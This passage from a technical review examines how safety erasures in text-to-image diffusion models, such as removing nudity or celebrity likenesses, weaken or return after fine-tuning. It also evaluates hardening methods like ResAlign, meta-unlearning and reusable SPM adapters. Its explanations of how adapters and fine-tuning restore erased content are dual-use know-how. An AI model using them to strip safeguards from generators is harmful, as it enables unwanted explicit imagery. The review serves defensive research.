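| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 | 10.0 → 26.7 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 | 0 → 0 |

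ESD lost almost all of its effect on celebrities and objects. Only UCE was stable throughout, and its test was harder, because Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the UCE model and used LoRA for the others. But UCE's stability on unsafe content means little, because it had erased little of that content before fine-tuning. The researchers had picked prompts for which the Q16 detector flags at least 70 percent of images, and it still flagged 65 percent of the images from the UCE model. SalUn also barely erased the objects or the unsafe content before fine-tuning.

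Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave similar results. With ESD, fine-tuning raised the rate for celebrities from 29 to 93 percent and the rate for unsafe content from 16 to 78 percent, while with UCE the rates again changed little. Ten celebrities erased with MACE began to return within 20 steps of fine-tuning.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also noticed that fine-tuned models sometimes produced erased objects when prompted for objects they were supposed to keep. For example, a model asked for an aeroplane sometimes produced an automobile, which had been erased. ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD all had this problem in at least one test, so UCE isn't entirely stable either. This is worse for users than a concept that returns only on request, because they may get the erased content without asking for it.

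In *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025), George, Dasaraju and colleagues took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which a concept had been erased and fine-tuned them on ten related concepts in turn, using 50 generated pictures of each. For the model with golf balls erased, the concepts ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards, and the researchers removed any picture that showed a golf ball. The table below gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on all ten concepts. Receler is an erasure method that adds small adapters to the network and trains them against adversarial prompts.

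| Method | Golf ball | Dog | Van Gogh's style | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98 | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| ESD | 0 → 54 | 18 → 100 | 8 → 44 | 24 → 73 |
| UCE | 1 → 11 | 0 → 5 | 31 → 53 | not reported |
| MACE | 0 → 15 | 28 → 49 | not reported | 16 → 70 |
| Receler | 0 → 4 | 0 → 22 | 0 → 13 | 0 → 61 |

George and colleagues count a concept as revived only if the classifier finds it in at least 30 percent of images and the images match their prompts almost as well as the original model's did. By this rule, nudity did not revive in the MACE and Receler models, even though the classifier found it in 70 and 61 percent of their images. For a safety test, the classifier's figure matters more, because an image can show nudity even if it matches its prompt poorly. The nudity test used only 20 prompts from I2P, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but increases of more than 50 points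 are too large to dismiss.

### What makes an erasure last

These results all show that ESD is fragile and that UCE is much more stable on names and objects. One likely reason is that UCE changes only the cross-attention layers. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared the two versions of ESD in a replication on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ESD-u, which does not change the cross-attention layers, golf balls returned after fine-tuning on only 50 pictures, and Van Gogh's style returned later. With ESD-x, which changes only those layers, golf balls took longer to return and the style did not return.

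Aladawi and colleagues' explanation, that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u edits, is incomplete because full fine-tuning also updates the cross-attention layers that UCE edits. Even when Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned only those layers after UCE, the celebrities hardly returned. How UCE edits the weights may therefore matter as much as which weights it edits. It maps a celebrity's name directly onto something general, such as "a person", and training on other names may do little to change that mapping.

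UCE's stability doesn't mean that the concept is gone, however. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes a deliberate attempt to restore Van Gogh's style by training LoRAs on pictures in that style. Within 100 updates, the style was back in more than 80 percent of images for five of six erasure methods, including UCE. The erased weights stayed frozen throughout, so an adapter can counteract an erasure without changing the edited weights.

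Researchers also apply erasure methods with varying care. Before any fine-tuning, UCE left golf balls in 1 percent of images in *The Illusion of Unlearning* but in 80 percent in the replication. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that the settings and the format of the text embeddings caused the difference. A developer can't rely on a method's published stability without testing the edited model.

The content of the new pictures matters too. Fine-tuning on Danbooru brought back more nudity than fine-tuning on Pokémon, and fine-tuning on pictures of other celebrities restored the erased celebrities almost completely. This may also explain why a LoRA trained on Pokémon did no harm to a fully edited ESD model while LoRAs trained on celebrities did.

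Theoretical explanations focus on this overlap. Following George and colleagues, Aladawi and colleagues attribute re-emergence to training steps that reduce the fine-tuning loss but increase the erasure loss. Ziv and Sharif compared the gradients for erasure and few-step distillation and found them almost unrelated. The same comparison during ordinary fine-tuning would show how often fine-tuning conflicts with erasure.

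Suriyakumar and colleagues worked out a simplified case, a linear model that predicts noise by multiplying a noisy picture by a matrix. A successful erasure means that the matrix produces nothing in certain directions. They show that the fine-tuning gradient has a component in those directions of at least

2 × √(1 − α) × √γ,

where α falls towards 0 as the noise increases and γ measures the overlap between the erased directions and those that fine-tuning uses. They also show that a small gradient can cause a large change in directions where the training pictures vary little, because the loss is nearly flat there.

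They conclude from this that any overlap makes some re-emergence inevitable, but that doesn't follow from their formula. They define γ by the worst-aligned direction, so it is 0 whenever fine-tuning uses even one direction perpendicular to the erased ones, and the bound then guarantees nothing. They also acknowledge that real generators are far from linear. The analysis helps explain how unrelated pictures could revive a concept, but the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

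### Newer models

Almost all these figures come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and there is less evidence for newer generators. Kim and colleagues trained a LoRA for FLUX Dev on the Pokémon pictures without first erasing anything. When they asked for a portrait signed by the artist, the original model added a signature in 3 percent of images and the fine-tuned model in 25 percent, although the Pokémon pictures contain no signatures. They believe fine-tuning undid some undisclosed safety training. But the fine-tuned model also makes more drawings, which often carry signatures, so there may be a simpler explanation. Kim and colleagues report that nudity increased as well, but they show selected examples and give no rates.

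Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, tested eleven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and some of them on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, and they report the same kind of failure on FLUX. They summarise the change in harmful output, Δ, as a robustness score:

robustness = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ)).

A score of 0.5 means no change, and a lower score means more harmful output. After full fine-tuning on ordinary captioned photographs, the three ESD models became slightly safer by this measure, scoring 0.68 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.60 on SDXL and 0.56 on Stable Diffusion 3. After fine-tuning with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, they became less safe, scoring about 0.3.

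The size of these changes is hard to interpret. The safety formula in *SPQR* measures harmfulness as a percentage, so a score of 0.3 corresponds to an increase of less than one percentage point, and even the lowest average score in the main comparison, 0.14, corresponds to less than two. Either the effects are far smaller than those in the other studies, or the published formula differs slightly from the one used to calculate the scores. Until it is clear which, *SPQR* is weak evidence that newer architectures lose their erasures to the same extent.

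Its rankings are more informative. For ESD and several other methods, LoRA training did the least damage, which is consistent with the harmless configuration in Kim's experiment, and UCE again did well. Alam and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved image quality for all eleven erased models, and that prompt following improved or stayed the same. A user who checked only pictures from ordinary prompts would see a better model and have no reason to suspect that an erasure had weakened.

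### Does fine-tuning restore the concept or amplify it?

Kim and colleagues' averages don't show that fine-tuning can make a model more harmful than it was before the erasure, as they claim. The highest average nudity rate for an erased and fine-tuned model is 40.0 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. The fairest comparison is with an unerased model fine-tuned on the same pictures. The erased model produced less nudity than this counterpart in all 60 combinations they report, which cover two erasure methods, two kinds of training, three sets of pictures and five sets of prompts, including the clean ones.

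In one case, an erased model exceeded the original model's rate. After the SDD model had LoRA training on Danbooru, NudeNet flagged 19 percent of its images from clean prompts, compared with 14 percent of the original's. But the unerased model reached 23 percent after training on the same pictures, so the pictures probably caused the increase. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, no revived concept appeared more often than in the original model.

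The claim of amplification is based on a DreamBooth test with five photographs of a sneaker and a prompt that asks for nudity. Kim and colleagues compared two adapters on the original model, without the safety adapter. Harmful images made up 62 percent of the output with the adapter trained on the erased model, compared with 32 percent with the one trained on the original model.

One would expect this if fine-tuning only restores what the erasure removed. In the example with a single weight, the adapter trained on the erased model learned +5, mostly to cancel the safety adapter's −4. The original model has nothing to cancel, so adding this adapter makes the weight overshoot to 15, while the other adapter gives 11. The test therefore supports the idea that the new adapter learns the reverse of the erasure, but it doesn't show that an erased model becomes worse than the original after normal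 fine-tuning and use.

The overshoot could still matter because users try adapters on other models. Someone who trains a sneaker adapter on a protected model could publish a file that makes an unprotected model generate more nudity, without either the maker or the users knowing why.

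## ResAlign and meta-unlearning: erasure trained to survive later fine-tuning

Modular LoRA protects an erasure only when the person fine-tuning has the unprotected weights, so it doesn't suit a public release. ResAlign and meta-unlearning try to build resistance to fine-tuning into the released weights. Both simulate fine-tuning during the erasure, check how much of the concept returns, and adjust the weights to reduce that. According to *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025), Zheng and Yeh had already used a two-level method of this kind, called IMMA, in 2024 to make image generators harder to train on harmful concepts.

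*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) mainly aims to stop people from deliberately retraining a model on erased content. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ResAlign, which is designed mainly for users who fine-tune on harmless pictures.

### The two-level objective

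ResAlign looks for weights θ that minimise

harm(θ) + α · drift(θ) + β · [harm(θ′) − harm(θ)],

where θ′ stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run that starts from θ. Harm is low when the model is bad at denoising explicit pictures. Drift measures how far the model's predictions on harmless prompts have moved from the original model's. The bracket is the harm that fine-tuning brings back, and α and β set the balance. The objective has two levels because the simulated run is itself a minimisation. It fits θ′ to the new pictures without regard to harm, and the outer training controls only the starting point.

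The outer training needs to know how a small change to θ would alter the harm at θ′. By the chain rule, this is the gradient of the harm at θ′ multiplied by a matrix that describes how the final weights depend on the starting weights. Each fine-tuning step contributes one factor to this matrix,

1 − step size × curvature,

where the curvature is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. An exact calculation has to store every intermediate model and work back through all of them. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Li, Gu and colleagues could fit only three steps on an A100 graphics card.

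### One simulated step

Suppose a model has a single weight w and its harm is w², so the concept is fully erased at w = 0. Fine-tuning on new pictures minimizes the loss ¼(w − 4)², which is lowest at w = 4. At w = 0 the gradient of this loss is −2, so one gradient descent step of size 1 moves the weight to 2, where the harm is 4. The concept has partly returned, even though the new pictures are unrelated to it.

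At w = 2, the gradient of the harm is 4. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss is ½, so moving the starting weight by 1 moves the final weight by 1 − ½ = ½. The gradient with respect to the starting weight is therefore ½ × 4 = 2. An outer update with step size 0.5 moves the starting weight from 0 to −1. Fine-tuning from there ends at 1.5, with a harm of 2.25 instead of 4.

However, the harm before fine-tuning rises from 0 to 1. This tradeoff is unavoidable with a single weight, but a real network has so many weights that the harm may be low both before and after fine-tuning.

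### Approximating the gradient

The cheapest shortcut ignores the matrix and uses the harm gradient at θ′ directly. In the example this gives 4 instead of the correct 2. ResAlign uses a better approximation, which assumes that fine-tuning ends close to where it began. It treats θ′ as the weights that minimise

fine-tuning loss(θ′) + (1/2γ) × (distance between θ′ and θ)²,

an expression known as a Moreau envelope. Differentiating the condition for this minimum gives an equation that involves only the final model:

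(curvature + 1/γ) × wanted gradient = (1/γ) × harm gradient at θ′.

ResAlign sets γ to 1 and solves the equation by repeating one calculation five times, starting from zero:

new estimate = harm gradient − curvature × old estimate.

In the example, the estimates are 4, 2, 3, 2.5 and 2.75, and further repetitions would approach 2.67. This is still too high, but closer to the correct value of 2 than the shortcut's 4. However, the formula doesn't depend on the number of fine-tuning steps. After two steps the correct factor would be ¼, but ResAlign's formula would still give ⅔.

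With the better approximation, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an unsafe rate of 7 percent after fine-tuning on one collection of pictures, compared with 16 percent with the shortcut. Training took 58 minutes instead of 50.

Gao and colleagues say they use automatic differentiation through the simulated steps, which is feasible because they tried runs of only one, three and five steps. Li, Gu and colleagues, however, say meta-unlearning uses the shortcut that takes less computation.

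### Making related knowledge degrade

Meta-unlearning adds a further loss to an existing erasure method such as ESD or UCE:

meta loss = −L(θ′, erased) − ζ × [L(θ′, harmless) − L(θ, harmless)].

Here L is the ordinary denoising loss, θ′ is the model after simulated training on the erased content, and ζ is a fixed weight. The first term rewards the model for remaining bad at the erased content after this training. The second rewards it for getting worse at harmless pictures during the same training, which Gao and colleagues call self-destruction. They reason that a model with nudity erased still retains related concepts, such as skin, that make nudity easier to relearn.

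For a small fine-tuning step, the loss shrinks the gradient for the erased pictures, which slows relearning. It also makes that gradient oppose the one for harmless pictures, so a step towards the erased concept damages related knowledge.

The evidence for self-destruction is limited, but the damage seems real and partly temporary. Gao and colleagues trained one protected model on nude pictures and prompted it with "woman". After one training step, the picture had no human features. Over the next 11 steps, the model recovered its ability to depict women, though the quality stayed rather low.

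Aladawi and colleagues object that self-destruction can't distinguish malicious from legitimate training. Gao and colleagues' samples suggest that the model doesn't self-destruct when trained on pictures of dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees. They did not test whether an artist could fine-tune it on life drawings, which would be a harder case.

### Results for ResAlign

Li, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of several erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 200 steps, using one picture per step. One training set had 200 pictures of people and artistic styles from DreamBench++, and the other had 100 pictures from DiffusionDB, a collection of images made by Stable Diffusion users. They measured the unsafe rate with NudeNet on 931 sexual prompts from I2P.

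The comparison includes SafeGen, which trains the model to blur explicit pictures; AdvUnlearn, which edits the text encoder; and LCFDSD, which is meant to separate harmful from harmless pictures in the model's latent space and comes from *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*. The first three columns give unsafe rates in percent. The FID and CLIP scores are for ordinary pictures generated before fine-tuning.

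| Model | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 36.0 | not reported | not reported | 16.9 | 31.2 |
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 | 16.9 | 30.3 |
| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 17.1 | 31.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 | 18.3 | 29.0 |
| LCFDSD, noise guidance | 7.9 | 22.4 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 30.1 |
| IMMA | not reported | 7.5 | 13.2 | not reported | not reported |
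| Meta-unlearning | not reported | 11.3 | 15.2 | not reported | not reported |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 18.2 | 31.0 |

ResAlign has by far the lowest rates after fine-tuning, with only a small loss of quality. AdvUnlearn's result is a worst case because the researchers also fine-tuned its text encoder, which many users leave frozen.

Part of ResAlign's lead comes from its erasure method. It trains the model to be as bad as possible at generating explicit pictures, so unsafe prompts often produce mosaics, streaks or distorted bodies, in which NudeNet detects little nudity. Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones can produce the same kinds of pictures. Li, Gu and colleagues warn that some of these pictures may disturb viewers.

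They also combined ResAlign with ESD's loss, which gives more natural pictures. The unsafe rate was 6.1 percent before fine-tuning, 8.2 percent after DreamBench++ and 11.8 percent after DiffusionDB. This is a better test of the simulation itself, and the increases are much smaller than for ESD alone. However, the combined version was fine-tuned with LoRA and plain ESD with full fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference.

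Most of the benefit comes from varying the simulated fine-tuning. On DreamBench++, the unsafe rate after fine-tuning was 22.7 percent without simulation and 18.3 percent when the simulation always used the same data and settings. It fell to 3.2 percent when the data varied, and to 1.9 percent when the settings varied as well. A fixed simulation apparently makes the model robust only to that kind of fine-tuning.

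Erasure that survives fine-tuning is of little use if it also stops the model from learning new subjects. The next table compares the original model with ResAlign after four kinds of personalisation. The CLIP and DINO scores measure how closely the new pictures resemble the training pictures, and higher is better. Each cell gives the original model's figure first, then ResAlign's.

| Method and subject | Unsafe rate, percent | CLIP similarity | DINO similarity |
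|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth, one dog | 36.5 / 0.2 | 0.953 / 0.947 | 0.876 / 0.861 |
| Custom Diffusion, art styles | 34.2 / 0.1 | 0.602 / 0.617 | 0.161 / 0.179 |
| LoRA, Pokémon | 32.7 / 0.3 | 0.654 / 0.651 | 0.455 / 0.433 |
| SVDiff, faces | 32.4 / 0.5 | 0.611 / 0.583 | 0.567 / 0.551 |

ResAlign learned almost as well as the original model in three cases and slightly better in the fourth. The clearest loss of CLIP similarity was on faces, perhaps because suppressing nudity also damages some of the model's ability to depict people.

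### How far the protection extends

ResAlign simulates fine-tuning runs of 5, 10, 20 or 30 steps, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA and varying the learning rate, optimiser and loss. The simulations did not include Custom Diffusion or SVDiff, so the low unsafe rates after fine-tuning with those two methods are evidence that the protection extends to other methods. In a separate test, a version trained on full fine-tuning and LoRA also resisted LyCORIS, another family of adapters, with an unsafe rate of 5.4 percent.

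The protection also lasted longer than the simulated runs. The unsafe rate stayed low for up to 500 steps, the longest run Li, Gu and colleagues report. But Suriyakumar's group fine-tuned for 1,000 steps and Kim's for 5,000, so users might fine-tune for longer than 500 steps.

Li, Gu and colleagues also applied ResAlign to Stable Diffusion 2.0, SDXL and two community variants, AnythingXL and PonyDiffusion. After LoRA training, unsafe rates were between 3.1 and 8.7 percent. These experiments show that ResAlign can harden a variant directly, but not that a variant would inherit the protection from a hardened source model. There are no published results for ResAlign or meta-unlearning on FLUX or other flow-matching models.

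Li, Gu and colleagues explain ResAlign's wider protection by treating fine-tuning as a small random change to the weights. The average increase in harm then depends on how sharply the harm curves around the starting point, and ResAlign favours flat regions. Real fine-tuning isn't random, though, and Kim's group suspects that it moves an erased model back towards its original weights. Li, Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the average can be small even when harm rises steeply in some directions, if it curves the opposite way in others.

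Gao and colleagues tested meta-unlearning with six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of images with nudity, first for ordinary erasure and then with meta-unlearning added. The explicit set came from five prompts for nude women, and the harmless set showed dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees. ESD-u-1 and ESD-u-3 use erasure strengths of 1 and 3. ESD-f-3 trains all the weights at strength 3, and RECE refines UCE.

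| Method | Before | Harmless, 300 steps | Explicit, 50 steps | Explicit, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 6.3 / 0 | 14.8 / 4.2 | 19.0 / 8.5 | 34.5 / 26.1 |
| ESD-u-3 | 3.5 / 0 | 6.3 / 2.8 | 26.8 / 3.5 | 33.8 / 26.8 |
| ESD-f-3 | 6.3 / 0 | 14.8 / 5.6 | 32.4 / 2.1 | 55.6 / 33.1 |
| SDD | 1.4 / 0 | 18.3 / 7.7 | 33.1 / 20.4 | 54.2 / 48.6 |
| UCE | 16.9 / 1.4 | 26.8 / 4.2 | 36.6 / 24.6 | 36.6 / 25.4 |
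| RECE | 4.9 / 4.2 | 7.7 / 5.6 | 16.2 / 7.0 | 22.5 / 13.4 |

Meta-unlearning lowered the nudity rate in every case, partly because it had erased more nudity before any fine-tuning. For ESD-u-3, harmless fine-tuning raised the rate by 2.8 points both with and without meta-unlearning. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 142 images, in which case 2.8 points would be four images.

The protection fades quickly when the model is fine-tuned on explicit pictures. For ESD-f-3 with meta-unlearning, the rate was 2.1 percent after 50 steps, 26.1 percent after 100 and 38.0 percent after 200. Simulating more fine-tuning steps during meta-unlearning didn't help. With ESD-u-3, the rate after explicit training was 26.8 percent for one simulated step and 32.4 percent for five, though the difference is only eight images.

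Image quality before fine-tuning changed little overall. FID worsened from 16.0 to 17.0 for ESD-u-1 but improved from 21.4 to 18.5 for ESD-f-3. Gao and colleagues also erased two cartoon characters and two artists' styles from SDXL. In their sample pictures, meta-unlearning resisted 100 steps of training on this content, but they don't report how often it did so.

Neither team tested distillation or merging. Few-step distillation can take thousands of updates and uses a different loss, so it goes far beyond the simulated fine-tuning runs. But if the hardened model is also the teacher, its outputs may help the student preserve the erasure. Merging needs no training but can change the weights a lot, which may violate ResAlign's assumption that changes are small. The same two-level objective could also protect debiasing if a measure of demographic imbalance replaced the measure of harm, but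 neither team tried this.

### Hardening without a simulation

Aladawi and colleagues' Projected Gradient Unlearning (PGU) hardens an erased model with 100 further training steps, without simulating fine-tuning. It first records how each layer responds to prompts for things that look like the erased concept, such as "pearl" and "egg" for golf balls. It then finds the main directions in these responses and removes the parts of each gradient that lie along them. For example, if a gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the update uses (0, 4).

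A comparison of PGU and meta-unlearning on ESD-u used the ten-stage fine-tuning and the 30 percent cutoff from *The Illusion of Unlearning*. Each stage uses concepts more distant from the erased one than the previous stage did. The percentages are the highest classifier rates during the test.

| Hardening | Van Gogh's style | Golf ball |
|---|---|---|
| None | Returns at stage 6 (71.4%) | Returns at stage 1 (75.0%) |
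| PGU | Doesn't return (28.6%) | Returns at stage 4 (40.0%) |
| Meta-unlearning | Returns at stage 7 (35.2%) | Doesn't return (22.5%) |

Meta-unlearning therefore worked well in an independent test with harmless pictures. Its apparent failure on Van Gogh's style is largely due to the 30 percent cutoff, since its result was just above it at 35.2 percent and PGU's was just below at 28.6 percent. Meta-unlearning took about 2 hours, compared with about 6 minutes for PGU. Li, Gu and colleagues needed about 12 hours for meta-unlearning in their own comparison.

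The mathematics doesn't support Aladawi and colleagues' claim that PGU guarantees later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure. PGU restricts only its own 100 updates, so a user's later training can move the weights in any direction. Golf balls did return at stage 4. Training the erased model for 100 extra steps without the projection would show how much of the benefit comes from the projection and how much from additional erasure training.

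### What hardening can do once the weights are public

The evidence suggests that anyone who has the weights can keep training until the concept returns. Meta-unlearning lost much of its effect within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on explicit pictures. In a test with only explicit pictures, ResAlign's unsafe rate reached about 24 percent, two-thirds of the original model's rate. Li, Gu and colleagues accept that perfect resistance to such training may be impossible. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, found that four related methods, including IMMA, lost much and sometimes all of their protection when the actual training differed from the simulated training.

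Defenders of hardening reply that most people who weaken an erasure do so by accident. Kim and colleagues say many users fine-tune for harmless purposes without knowing the risk, and Li, Gu and colleagues call harmless fine-tuning the dominant case. This is plausible, but neither group measures how people fine-tune. There is stronger evidence that hardening helps in such cases. After harmless fine-tuning, ResAlign kept the unsafe rate below 7 percent, while ESD's rate reached between 17 and 22 percent.

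Some users fall between these two groups, such as someone who trains on a badly filtered collection. Li, Gu and colleagues tested this case by mixing explicit pictures into their training sets. When a fifth of the pictures were explicit, most other methods approached the original model's unsafe rate. ResAlign's rate also rose with the share of explicit pictures, but stayed well below theirs.

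## Erasure modules reused across models and updated over time

ResAlign hardens one model at a time, so Li, Gu and colleagues had to run it again for each community variant they wanted to protect. A developer could instead train a small, separate erasure file once and load it onto every related model. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a file and called it a concept-SemiPermeable Membrane (SPM), because it is meant to block one concept and let the others through.

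### A one-dimensional adapter

An SPM is a LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible. A layer with weight matrix W normally turns its input x into Wx. The SPM leaves W alone and trains two vectors, r and s, so that the layer gives

y = Wx + (r · x) s.

The product r · x is a number that measures how strongly the input matches the unwanted concept. The layer adds the correction vector s in proportion to that number.

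For example, a layer might have two inputs and two outputs, with r = (1, −1) and s = (−1.5, 0). If a prompt for the cartoon dog Snoopy produces the input (3, 1), which W turns into (4, 2), then r · x is 3 − 1 = 2, the correction is (−3, 0), and the output becomes (1, 2). If a prompt for another character produces the input (1, 1), r · x is 0 and the output stays the same.

Lyu and colleagues attach such a pair of vectors to the linear and convolutional layers of Stable Diffusion's denoising network, which adds about 0.05 percent to its size. Raising the rank to 2, 4 or 8 did not consistently improve results.

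The erasure loss is ESD's, with the empty prompt as the usual substitute for the concept. On its own, this loss also changes pictures of other things, so Lyu and colleagues added an anchoring loss. It draws other concepts at random and penalises the squared difference between the model's predictions with and without the SPM. The probability of drawing a concept is proportional to

(1 − |cosine|)^α,

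where the cosine compares its text vector with that of the erased concept and α is set to 1. A concept with a cosine of 0.2 is therefore eight times as likely to be drawn as one with a cosine of 0.9. This protects distant concepts most and lets near-synonyms disappear along with the target, as "Mickey Mouse" should when the target is "Mickey".

During image generation, a second safeguard multiplies the correction by a strength that depends on the prompt. The strength is either the similarity between the CLIP text vectors of the prompt and the concept or the share of the concept's word pieces that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. For a long description of a night sky that ends with "in the style of Van Gogh", the similarity is only 0.46, but the strength is 1 because both parts of the name appear in the prompt.

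The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 when Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy alone, and then Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob together. The Snoopy column gives the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the name, which was 74.4 before erasure. The Pikachu column gives the FID between pictures of Pikachu made before and after erasure, so a higher figure means more unintended change. The last column gives the FID on everyday captions, which was 13.24 before erasure. Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia are fine-tuning methods that steer a concept towards a chosen substitute.

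| Method | Snoopy, one / three erased | Pikachu, one / three erased | Everyday captions, one / three erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44.5 / 46.9 | 72.2 / 137.2 | 13.68 / 13.46 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.8 / 60.9 | 71.2 / 102.8 | 15.42 / 15.50 |
| Selective Amnesia | 64.6 / 64.5 | 43.0 / 167.8 | 16.84 / 18.32 |
| SPM | 55.5 / 53.7 | 18.6 / 33.2 | 13.24 / 13.26 |

SPM does by far the least damage to Pikachu, but ESD removes Snoopy more thoroughly. The two safeguards explain much of this. In a test that erased Mickey Mouse, an SPM without them lowered the similarity from 71.9 to 45.7 but changed pictures of Snoopy a great deal (FID 103.5). With both safeguards, the similarity fell only to 63.0, and Snoopy's FID was 31.3. Lyu and colleagues argue that the character is gone in both cases and that the remaining difference is in backgrounds and other details. Their sample pictures support this,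 but they did not have people judge a larger set.

### What Lyu and colleagues measured, and where they only show pictures

Lyu and colleagues report 85.3 percent fewer NudeNet nudity detections on the 4,703 I2P prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model on which they trained the SPM. Erasing nudity also needed special settings, with 15,000 training updates instead of the usual 3,000 and a strength of 2.

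They then loaded SPMs from Stable Diffusion 1.4, without further training, onto version 1.5 and three popular community variants, Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and DreamShaper-8. The evidence that this works is a set of sample pictures, without counts. The appendix adds Chilloutmix pictures for eight I2P prompts, with and without the nudity SPM, but also gives no counts. The pictures show that transfer is possible, but not how often it fails.

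Lyu and colleagues report one failure, in which the nudity SPM left characters undressed in community models at a strength of 1. They had to raise the strength to 2 by hand. Their settings for the main nudity test also list a strength of 2, so it isn't clear whether the community models needed a higher strength than the original model did. In another test, a module for cats worked on community models that tend to draw cats as people, but the people they drew often still had cat ears.

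A module that removes the same share of nudity from every model variant would still leave more of it in some than in others. Patel and colleagues counted 291 nudity detections on I2P for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 744 for the few-step version of DreamShaper 8. Removing 85.3 percent would leave about 43 in the first and 109 in the second. Nobody has published a measurement of the module's effect across variants, although it would require only generating the I2P pictures on each variant with and without the module.

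### Why a module can work on a relative

A fine-tuned variant starts from its ancestor's weights and usually stays fairly close to them. It has the same layers, and the numbers passed between them keep roughly the same meaning. If the text encoder is also unchanged, the word "Snoopy" enters the network as the same vectors. In the small example, a variant might produce the input (3.2, 0.9) instead of (3, 1). Then r · x is 2.3 instead of 2, so the correction is a little stronger but still points in the right direction.

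The most obvious obstacle is the shape of the layers. The vector r needs one entry for each input. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 represent each text token with 768 numbers, while the 2.x versions use a different encoder and represent each token with 1,024. A module that edits the layers where the text enters therefore has to be adapted to move between the two families. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are transformers, so they have no matching layers for most of an SPM built for the older U-Net. Lyu and colleagues also erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, but trained new SPMs for each.

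A mismatch in meaning is harder to notice, because the file loads without an error. Suppose a separately trained model has layers of the same shape but represents Snoopy as (1, 3). Then r · x is −2 and the correction is (+3, 0), which strengthens what it was supposed to suppress. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to change the representation that much, but a variant trained on many pictures of the erased concept may have learned it partly in new directions that r doesn't respond to. A nudity module could therefore work least well on the variants that most need it.

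The abstract's claim that SPMs can erase concepts from most diffusion models at once is too broad, because the four models in the transfer test are all closely related to the one the SPMs were trained on.

### When reuse is cheaper

Lyu and colleagues estimate the training cost in hours on one A100 graphics card. For c concepts and n models, the formulas are

SPM: 1.2 × c

ESD: 0.7 × c × n

Concept Ablation: 0.4 × c × n.

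Erasing 20 concepts from five models takes 24 hours with SPM, 40 with Concept Ablation and 70 with ESD. Selective Amnesia, the slowest method, would take 4,100 hours. SPM takes longer than ESD for a single model, but for two models it still takes 1.2 hours per concept, while ESD takes 1.4. SPM and Concept Ablation take the same time for three models.

Reuse is less favourable for the nudity SPM, which needs five times as many updates. If training time grows in proportion, it takes about 6 hours, and reuse saves time over ESD only from the ninth model on.

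SPMs also slow down generation. Lyu and colleagues report that an image takes 3 seconds without them and 0.15 seconds more for each concept, so 20 concepts double the time. In the example with five models, SPM saves 46 hours of training compared with ESD, but 3 extra seconds per image would cancel that saving after 55,200 images, or about 11,000 per model. A busy image service would soon make that many, though a hobbyist may never do so. The operator could avoid the delay by merging the modules into the weights at a fixed strength, but would then lose the prompt-dependent strength that protects other concepts.

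The formulas assume that every method except SPM has to start again for each model. But any erasure stored as a LoRA can be loaded onto another model with matching layers, so the saving may come more from reuse than from SPM's design. Users can also leave out an SPM released as a separate file, a weakness it shares with Modular LoRA.

### From a teacher to its few-step student

A teacher's erasure module can also be reused on its student. Ziv and Sharif moved the teacher's EraseAnything LoRA to the student, from FLUX Dev to FLUX SCFM and from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to Turbo. In both families, the transferred LoRA erased more than one trained directly on the student, but it did not match the erased teacher.

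The exact rates appear only in a bar chart, but other results give their range. On the 1,000 explicit prompts, the transferred LoRA must leave FLUX SCFM with a NudeNet rate between 8.2 percent, the erased teacher's rate, and 16.3 percent, the rate after direct erasure. For Turbo, the range is 14.8 to 29.9 percent. DICE, which was trained on the students themselves, left 5.3 percent on FLUX SCFM and 3.2 percent on Turbo. Transferring EraseAnything therefore works better than applying it directly to these students, but DICE erases more nudity than either.

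This comparison may understate how well transfer can work, because EraseAnything was not the strongest method on the teachers. ESD left FLUX Dev at 5.7 percent and Large at 8.2 percent. An ESD LoRA trained on the teacher and moved to the student might come close to DICE, but Ziv and Sharif report transfer only for EraseAnything.

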